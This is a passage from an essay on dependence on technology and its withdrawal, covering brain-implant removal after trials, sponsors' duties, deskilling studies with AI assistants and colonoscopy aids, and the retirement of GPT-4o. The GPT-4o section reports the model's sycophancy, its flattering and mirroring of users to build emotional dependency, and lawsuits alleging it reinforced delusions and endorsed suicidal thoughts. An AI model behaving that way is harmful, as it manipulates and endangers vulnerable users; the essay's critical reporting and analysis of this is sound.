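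Tesink and colleagues examine the extended view without endorsing it. They argue that if the device was part of her mind, removing it could infringe her right to mental integrity whether or not she suffered afterwards, just as tearing a page from Otto's notebook would infringe his. On an internalist view, removing it might infringe the right only because of the anguish it caused. On the extended view, patients would therefore not have to prove psychological harm, which is useful when nobody has measured that harm. But the view also applies to far more than implants. Tesink and colleagues accept that taking away a prisoner's smartphone might infringe his mental integrity too. If infringements are that common, many must be justified, and we would still need to decide whether removing her device was.

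Patient 3's case is a problem for any rule that protects a device on the basis of its close connection to the brain. Her device was as closely connected as Leggett's and as constantly active, yet she experienced it as alien. Cassinadri, who calls her "patient S", concludes that the right should cover a device only if it extends the person's self as well as her thinking. The person must experience the device as part of herself and be able to step back and judge whether it serves her aims. He also puts protecting the person, including from harm by her own device, ahead of protecting the device from outside interference.

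This ranking is sensible, and it would apply to an assistant that manipulates its user, but it makes the right depend heavily on how a person feels about a device. Patient 1 gained confidence and control without thinking that the implant had changed him, and he might have lost a lot of freedom if it had stopped. It seems unfair that he would have a weaker claim than Leggett because he was less attached to his implant.

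A narrower account would probably exclude even her. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny and colleagues limit threats to mental integrity to technologies that bypass reasoning and reliably alienate people from their own mental states. Galvin found removal a relief, so removal hardly alienates people reliably. Others doubt that new rights are needed. The legal scholar Bublitz argues that existing rights, such as privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought, already protect people against the main threats from neurotechnology.

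### Prior agreement and safety

The simplest defence of removal is that participants agree to it. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss people who sign forms saying that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends, but who later experience it as part of themselves. The company or institution that pays for the trial (the sponsor) could reply that nobody misled these participants, that they volunteered to test something unproven, and that they would never have had the device if the sponsor had been obliged to support it for life.

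Zhao and Lin accept that the original consent can usually be valid, but they treat whether it still justifies removal after years of use as a separate question. At the start, a participant cannot know what it is like to depend on the device. They concede that this is also true of childbirth, serious illness and many treatments. They argue that long-term implants differ because the device a participant agreed to give up may since have become part of how she acts.

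They also reply to the suggestion that Leggett's earlier agreement should bind her like an advance directive. Doctors do not normally enforce a directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind. As far as anyone reports, Leggett was still competent when she wanted to keep the implant.

According to Vooijs and colleagues, Gilbert and his co-authors go further and suggest that the operation created a new "symbiotic person", who must give her own consent to removal. That conclusion does not require a new legal person. Surgeons need a competent patient's consent for any operation, and a form she signed three years earlier does not allow them to open her skull against her present wishes.

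But this only gives Leggett a right to refuse surgery. It does not oblige anyone to replace batteries, repair leads or update the algorithm, and without that support her refusal would have done her little good. Her earlier agreement is therefore a weak justification for operating on her, though it is stronger evidence of what the company had promised, which apparently did not include maintaining the device indefinitely.

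The safety argument is harder to answer. If the battery had run out, a lead had broken or the implant had become infected, NeuroVista would no longer have been there to help. Zhao and Lin add that electrodes can move, that tissue can grow around them, and that an old implant may prevent a patient from getting a better one. An unsupported warning device could also become dangerous without anyone noticing. If Leggett had taken the absence of a red light to mean that she could safely get into the bath, and the device had missed a seizure, she could have been worse off than with no device.

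The argument shows that keeping the implant without support was a bad option, but not that support had to be unavailable. The Dutch patient with mania had two bad options because of his illness and the limits of the treatment, whereas Leggett had two bad options because nobody had set aside money for the end of the trial. Her consent may have been reasonable in the circumstances, but she could still complain that other people had created them.

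### What sponsors owe after a trial

Published guidelines already favour continued access. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki calls for it when participants still need an intervention that the trial identified as beneficial, and the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences asks sponsors to plan for it. But Cassinadri and Ienca point out that sponsors are legally obliged to maintain an implant only if the trial agreement requires it, which it usually doesn't. People can also disagree about what counts as beneficial under the guidelines. NeuroVista's device helped Leggett a great deal, but it worked that well for only three of the ten people who finished the trial.

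One argument for a duty starts from the relationship between researchers and participants, which the ethicist Goering and her colleagues call "moral entanglement". As Zhao and Lin explain it, a team that implants a device, teaches someone to use it and sees her come to rely on it has helped to create her dependence, so it has responsibilities that the original protocol may not mention. These need not include indefinite support, but the team can't treat her as if her contract had simply expired.

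*Identity Theft, Deep Brain Stimulation, and the Primacy of Post-trial Obligations* (2024) makes a stronger claim, based on patients' accounts from two DBS trials, one for traumatic brain injury and one for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It argues that illness or injury had robbed these patients of their identity and stimulation could restore it, so withdrawing access would be a metaphorical identity theft and a breach of disability law. The metaphor is unfair to a sponsor that runs out of money, because a thief intends to take what belongs to someone else. A more persuasive comparison comes from a BCI user with a spinal cord injury, quoted in Gilbert's conference slides, who expected losing the device to be much like the trauma of the injury itself.

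The main objection is cost. Some of the ethicists whom Vooijs and colleagues review fear that researchers could not afford to run such trials if they had to provide care, updates and replacement parts for life. Future patients would then lose treatments so that a few current patients could keep theirs. This is a serious objection to an unlimited duty, but it is less convincing against a limited one, such as a requirement to fund several years of maintenance or to contract another organisation to take over. Such arrangements would have to be in place before the first operation, because a company that later goes bankrupt may be unable to meet its duty to patients.

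Zhao and Lin propose an end-of-trial procedure in which the team treats leaving the research and removing the device as separate decisions, and asks participants about removal again once they have lived with the device. An ethics panel would assess how much each participant has come to depend on the device, whether it is safe to keep, what the participant wants and whether anyone can support the device. A participant who depends on the device, wants it and can safely keep it with support would keep it by default.

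This procedure would have improved how the decision about Leggett's implant was made more than it would have changed the outcome. She depended on the implant and wanted to keep it, but nobody could support it. Zhao and Lin would then have the panel explain the risks of keeping it anyway and reconsider. She might well have had the same operation, though with counselling and an acknowledgement of her loss, because a fair procedure at the end of a trial cannot make up for money that was lacking from the start.

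These problems now extend beyond trials. In March 2026, China approved an implanted BCI that helps people with paralysis move their hands, the first invasive BCI approved for routine clinical use in any country. Zhao and Lin note that Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing such implants but has no arrangement for keeping them after a trial. They worry that this will make removal the default. People who receive an implant as ordinary patients could become just as dependent on it as trial participants, but guidelines on post-trial access would not automatically protect them.

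### Leaving and being cut off

Galvin needed the company to take her complaints seriously and help her get rid of the device, while Leggett needed the same company to keep operating. According to Vooijs and colleagues, researchers' duty not to abandon their participants covers both needs. It can mean continued access for someone who benefits, or a removal that the researchers arrange and pay for if someone wants to return to her earlier state.

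Both claims rest on the idea that the person who lives with the device should decide whether to keep using it. They are compatible as long as a provider can treat each person differently, but in practice they can compete for the same money. One study in the review put the average cost of removing a DBS system at $12,729, and insurers generally do not cover investigational implants. A sponsor that spends its whole reserve on maintenance may leave a patient like Galvin to pay for her own removal surgery.

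Protecting patients from being cut off can also make it harder for them to stop using a device. A sponsor that must support everyone who becomes dependent has a reason to keep trials short or exclude people who might become attached. It could also use a patient's dependence to argue against letting her stop. Zhao and Lin's default avoids the worst of this because it applies only if she wants to keep the device, and they give a competent participant's preference "substantial weight". But substantial weight is not quite enough when she wants to stop. Her decision should then settle the matter, however much she depends on the device, unless removal surgery would be too dangerous. Only she should be able to waive her protection against being cut off.

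Sometimes one person needs both protections. A patient who wants to give up a device may be safe only if the provider keeps supporting it while she learns to manage without it. The office manager might decide to leave her assistant but need it for another month while she moves her files and takes back work it has been doing. If the provider closed her account on the day she gave notice, she would have left, but with much more disruption than necessary.

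Her claim to continued service is weaker than Leggett's in some ways. She does not have a life-threatening illness, and she can probably switch to another assistant, whereas Leggett had no alternative device. But the provider has a weaker excuse for cutting her off, because it can keep an old version running for a while without surgery or the risk of a brain infection. She may have accepted terms that allow it to end the service at any time, but she did so two years ago, before she knew how much she would rely on it.

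## Working without AI after working with it

Suppose the office manager gets her extra month and then gives up the assistant. How much she loses by leaving will depend largely on how well she can work alone. She might do badly for three reasons. Last year the charity began applying for a new kind of grant, and because the assistant drafted every application, she never learned to write one. She used to write to the council herself, but after two years without practice she may have become slow and clumsy at it. Or she may still be able to write a good letter but give up after ten minutes, because the work now feels unreasonably hard.

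The right remedy for someone who struggles to work without AI depends on the reason. If she never learned the skill, she needs to be taught it. If the skill has decayed, she needs practice, and if she has become less willing to try, she may only need a good reason to. People often call all three "deskilling", but *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for the decay of an existing skill through disuse.

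Researchers can look for such losses with a removal test, in which they take the assistance away and compare people's performance with that of people who never had it. The test can show that people do worse, but it may not show which of the three reasons is responsible.

### Three experiments with the help removed

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first twelve, while the control group worked alone. The researchers had loaded each problem and its solution into the assistant, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants knew that the assistant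 would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. It disappeared after the twelfth, and everyone tried the same three final problems unaided.

Participants could skip problems, and they saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. Pay was fixed and mistakes carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that a participant had stopped trying.

While the AI group had the assistant, they solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the final problems, the pattern reversed in all three experiments:

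| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Solved unaided (AI / control) | Skipped (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 control participants and only six of the 191 in the AI group. This removed the weakest members of the control group but left most of those in the AI group, so part of the 17-point gap would probably have appeared even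 if the assistant had done no harm.

The second experiment began with 667 people, who were all given three easy problems before anyone had AI. Those who failed the attention check or solved none of the three were excluded, which removed similar shares of the AI group (11.7%) and the control group (12.9%). This time the control group had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant, so a sudden change on the screen could no longer explain the result.

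The AI group still did worse, but by six points, about a third of the original gap. They also skipped slightly more often, though a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The better of the two fraction experiments therefore confirms that people performed worse after using AI, but not that they gave up more. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger than average among participants who used the assistant to get answers.

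In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. Each question asked how the writer of one short text would respond to another. The AI group had help with five questions but not with the last three. On those three, they solved fewer and skipped more than the other participants, and both differences were significant. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts so quickly. They had only one pretest question for screening people, but both differences remained when they dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group.

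The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and adults do not forget fractions in that time, so decay cannot explain these results. The remaining explanations are missed practice and less willingness to try.

Missed practice probably explains a good deal. The control group had worked through eleven or twelve problems themselves before reaching the final ones. In both fraction experiments, the first of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. A control participant had already tried to solve it, and had seen the solution if she got it wrong, whereas someone in the AI group might only have copied the answer. To this extent, the experiments measure what people miss by not practising rather than the loss of something they had.

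It is harder to tell whether people also became less willing to try. Liu and colleagues describe skipping as a measure of motivation "independent of ability", but people also skip problems because they cannot solve them, and the AI group, which had less practice, would have found the final problems harder. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped more problems and also gave more wrong answers (23% against 15%), so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

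Liu and colleagues offer two reasons why persistence might fall. If an assistant routinely finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so ordinary work feels like a struggle. People who rarely struggle with a problem alone also don't learn what they can manage. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Participants also had little reason to persevere, since they earned the same whether or not they solved the problems, whereas the office manager can't skip a letter that a tenant needs by Friday.

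### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Another 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and they solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who reported not using the assistant, solved 89%.

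These results do not show that hints are harmless and answers harmful. Participants chose which to ask for, and Liu and colleagues warn that the difference may not be causal. People who ignored the assistant worked alone, just like the control group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. The assistant cannot have caused this gap, since neither group used it. More likely, people who turn down answers are more diligent or more confident to begin with. The four groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was three easy questions, which would not detect a difference in diligence.

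In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI chat assistant, and the other half had only documentation and web search. The AI group scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards and the control group about 67%, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human skill. Engineer's Codex reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished the task in about 19.5 minutes and the control group in 23, but the difference was not significant.

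InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the AI assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall gap between developers with and without it, whom Shen and Tamkin assigned at random. Shen and Tamkin also worked at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so their employer had no commercial interest in this result.

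The library was new to everyone in this study, so it is a clear case of people not learning a skill rather than losing one. The assistant was a chatbot that answered questions. A coding agent that completes the whole task would leave a beginner even less to practise, although we can't tell from this study how much less she would learn.

### School mathematics and essays

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes the best-known field experiment on the subject. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that the tutor raised those students' practice grades by 48%, but once they had lost access to it, they did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it, a deficit that the practice grades did not reveal.

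Researchers have found signs of the same pattern outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined records from an adaptive mathematics programme before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students got worse at word problems, which AI could easily solve, on supervised tests but seemed to improve on unsupervised work. The supervised tests included review questions assigned at random, so the decline was not due to a change in which students received them. However, the researchers had to infer that students were using AI. The inference is reasonably strong, since AI is an obvious reason for the same students to appear better at home and worse under supervision, but a randomised comparison would be stronger evidence.

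*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) received a lot of attention for much weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues measured electrical activity in the brain while people wrote SAT essays. People who used ChatGPT had the lowest neural engagement, according to the gastroenterologist Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). This does not show that they had lost any ability, just as taking the lift does not show that someone can't climb the stairs. The study tested stopping only in a final session, when the groups swapped conditions and people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Too few people took part in that session to show whether months of assisted writing make unaided writing worse.

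### Tutors that limit the harm

Bastani and colleagues also tested a second version of their tutor, with guardrails meant to support learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) and other reviews report that it largely avoided the harm. The experiment is stronger evidence than the surveys of hint-takers because the researchers, not the students, decided who would use which version. It suggests that the damage came from how the first tutor helped. But avoiding harm is a modest achievement, since a tutor's students should end up knowing more than students who practised alone.

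Some AI tools may help people learn. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainee doctors who had learned with AI later did better than others, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

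A product can also encourage people to do more of the work themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some participants received feedback designed to make them reflect on their own thinking while they learned with an AI assistant. They delegated fewer problems to the assistant, and their odds of answering each question correctly in a later unaided test were about 50% higher. The confidence interval for that increase just included no effect, so the result is promising but not settled. Rewarding participants for effort made no significant difference.

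In the same experiment, access to AI did not significantly lower unaided scores. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI also did no worse once it was gone, and those with less education did slightly better. This may be because the follow-up came immediately and did not require a new task that used the same skills. Using AI for one task seems more likely to make people worse at the next when the next task depends on exactly the practice that the AI replaced, as it did for the students and the programmers.

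People may not notice whether they have learned anything. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game where the goal was to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those with AI finished with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for those who played alone. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher than the other group rated theirs. Those who had done best with AI tended to do worse without it. Similarly, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, AI users did worse alone than their scores with help suggested. The office manager therefore should not judge how well she writes alone by the letters she has been sending.

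### Endoscopists after AI became routine

All these people were learning or practising something. Strictly speaking, only someone who is already skilled can be deskilled, and most of the evidence on this kind of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

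*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

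Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or large. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the additional growths the doctors missed were mainly less dangerous ones.

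AI came to all four centres at about the same time, so the comparison was not randomised, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this heavier workload could be responsible. Zhou adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also thinks the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

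Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. But they point out that the later patients included more men and that sedation was used more often, both of which would normally raise the detection rate.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the 28.4% before they had any AI, though not significantly so in statistical terms. This makes the result harder to interpret. If the doctors had only come to rely on the AI, we would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before it was introduced. Perhaps the patients or the pace of work had changed in a way that lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Or perhaps the AI helped these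 doctors very little while making them less watchful.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, a lapse of attention is a more likely explanation than a loss of skill. The doctors had decades of experience, the study covered only a few months, and they were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen, as if waiting for it to point something out.

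In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, which they called "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on the system to spot growths may concentrate on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed without AI disappear. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials were needed to test whether the effect was real.

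### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing so far to a replication. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry already recorded this.

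| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so Pedersen and colleagues found no deskilling and no lasting improvement. For the experienced doctors, a fall as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because their examinations in the last phase came, on average, about two years after their first one in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed only 14 to 25 examinations after losing access to AI.

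Pedersen and colleagues think the results of the two studies may differ because of timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who will have the system back tomorrow may stay in the habit of waiting for it, and that habit may fade once the system is gone for good. If so, the Polish effect would be temporary. This explanation is reasonable, but the Norwegian study cannot confirm it, because the researchers saw no drop in performance from which the doctors could recover. The experienced doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it.

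*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a larger Japanese study, followed doctors for three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. It matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to the same number done without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and those with low rates stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that long-term use need not make skilled people worse, because the doctors moved between the two conditions much as the Polish doctors had. But the study was observational and covered only one hospital, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

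The detection rate itself may be misleading, because a doctor who finds one tiny adenoma counts the same as one who finds a dangerous tumour. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the system may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Although that would be a problem with using AI rather than with stopping, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while her judgment about what matters got worse.

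Research on pilots gives some reason to worry about judgment in particular. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If the same is true of office work, the office manager might still write a good letter without her assistant but fail to notice which of forty messages needs an answer today.

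None of this shows that doctors should avoid AI. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a trial at US veterans' hospitals in which the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had access to AI and fell slightly elsewhere. The lead author, Jason Dominitz, still considers deskilling an open question. For patients, better detection might outweigh a small loss of unaided skill, provided the system rarely fails. The loss would matter more to a hospital that wanted to switch systems or stop using AI, because it would then depend on what its doctors could do alone.

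### How long it lasts and whether practice helps

Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the evening. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students took quizzes straight after a programming task and two days later. Those who had used AI did better on the task but remembered less of what they had written. They scored 41% on the first quiz, compared with 53% for students who had worked alone, and 39% on the second, compared with 52%. The AI group had taken in less at the start and then forgot at about the same rate as the others. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting effects on undergraduates after coursework with AI.

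It makes sense that these gaps would last, because they concern things people never learned. A loss of patience or attention could fade much sooner, perhaps after a few days of ordinary work, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

Even less is known about the effects of using AI for months, as the office manager has. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed factual claims with an AI. They judged claims more accurately while the AI was present, but over the four weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims alone. The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims might explain the decline. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and describes an erosion of skills, but its evidence on this point is how confident people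 felt about solving and checking problems, which may not match their actual skill.

The largest gap in the research is whether practice restores performance. *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as the easiest of these harms to repair in principle, because people can resume the practice that AI displaced. This is plausible, since people often relearn something faster than they first learned it. But no trial seems to have taken people whose unaided performance had fallen after using AI and measured whether practice restored it, or how much practice they needed. Pedersen and colleagues come closest, but the performance of the doctors they studied had not fallen.

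A trial could separate the three reasons and measure recovery. Researchers would test experienced workers before they had AI, give half of them an assistant for several months, then take it away and test everyone every week. The researchers could also pay a random half of the workers for correct answers. If payment alone closed the gap in performance, the workers had mostly stopped trying. If the gap closed gradually as they practised, the skill had decayed. If it remained only on tasks that first came up while they had the assistant, they had never learned those tasks and would need teaching.

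Some doctors recommend practice without AI before such results are available. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI switched off and record how well doctors perform with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees. Neither group cites a trial showing that such sessions preserve skills, and the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they worked without AI on many days. The content of the practice may therefore matter as much as the amount. If the office manager writes one letter a week alone but leaves the hard parts for the assistant to fix the next morning, she isn't practising what she would have to do if she stopped using it.

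## The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The office manager can plan when to stop using her assistant, but her provider can also decide for her by withdrawing the model behind it. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. The company removed it for most users in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Thousands of people protested. Meanwhile, other users and bereaved families were suing OpenAI over harm they blamed on ChatGPT.

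### Two removals in six months

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users with no real warning. During the launch broadcast, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers.

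The restored GPT-4o did not always answer the users who selected it. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. In October, Altman promised that paying adults would keep GPT-4o, at least for the time being.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". According to OpenAI, newer models had better personalities and more settings for tone, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

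The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished, only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o everywhere at once. Developers can build OpenAI's models into their own software through its API, a service separate from ChatGPT. The version of GPT-4o that followed ChatGPT's updates disappeared from the API on 17 February, but Wu found that a fixed version from November 2024 was still available there in August 2026.

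### Harm and the lawsuits

OpenAI's announcement did not mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that company officials had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer alternatives.

The main complaint about GPT-4o was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the answers users preferred. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update in April 2025, but the earlier version it restored was also sycophantic. The Journal's report attributes both the model's popularity and its dangers to the way it formed emotional connections with people by mirroring and encouraging them. If that is right, OpenAI could not easily have removed the danger while keeping what the model's admirers loved.

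Plaintiffs in California allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of these lawsuits. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, as reported in Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

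Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states accuse the company of manipulating users and building dependency through sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion.

These are allegations, and some may not concern GPT-4o. One of the newest cases involves a 15-year-old boy's conversations in March and April 2026, when GPT-4o was no longer in ChatGPT. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for well over a year, so it would probably appear in many such cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

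### What the protesters wanted

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and found signs of "instrumental dependency", meaning reliance on the model as a tool, in about 13% of them, and signs of attachment to it as a companion in about 27%. Around 6% expressed both, and most posts fitted none of the coders' ten categories.

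The 13% figure includes many posts that were not about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, mentioned productivity or automating tasks. Most of the others appear to come from a category called "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood. Some users depended on GPT-4o for their living, including one who called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business", but they were a small part of this protest.

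Lai also tested whether people who felt the change had been forced on them protested differently, using a computer search of the posts for phrases about losing a choice, demands about rights and consent, and expressions of grief, attachment or betrayal. Of the 72 posts that explicitly described a loss of choice, 30.6% also made a demand about rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Expressions of grief and attachment were about equally common in both groups, at 15.3% and 13.6%. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

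The difference comes entirely from only 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which mentioned rights. Among the 41 posts that described a loss of choice in milder terms, the share mentioning rights was no higher than in the other posts. The two measures also overlap in meaning, even though Lai kept the word lists separate, because someone who writes that a company forced a change on her is already close to demanding a say in it. The study also doesn't rule out a link with grief, since the confidence interval runs from a third less grief to nearly twice as much.

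The sample has wider problems, several of which Lai acknowledges. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and people writing in public may exaggerate their grief or anger. The word search missed most of the posts that human readers thought described a loss of choice. Above all, #keep4o is a hashtag for people who want to keep GPT-4o, so someone who preferred GPT-5 or was relieved to be rid of the old model had little reason to post there.

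Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined each category and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, apply the definitions. About 93% of the posts were clear enough to analyse. The most common main theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it (15.3%), followed by people's experiences with the model (14.9%). Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch.

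About 40% of the analysed posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Just 11% cited personalised help or a history of working together. Almost half of the analysed posts also made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
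|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| An end to routing and other changes in the model's behaviour | 20.9% |
| More control over which model they used | 19.8% |
| Fair notice, time to switch and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
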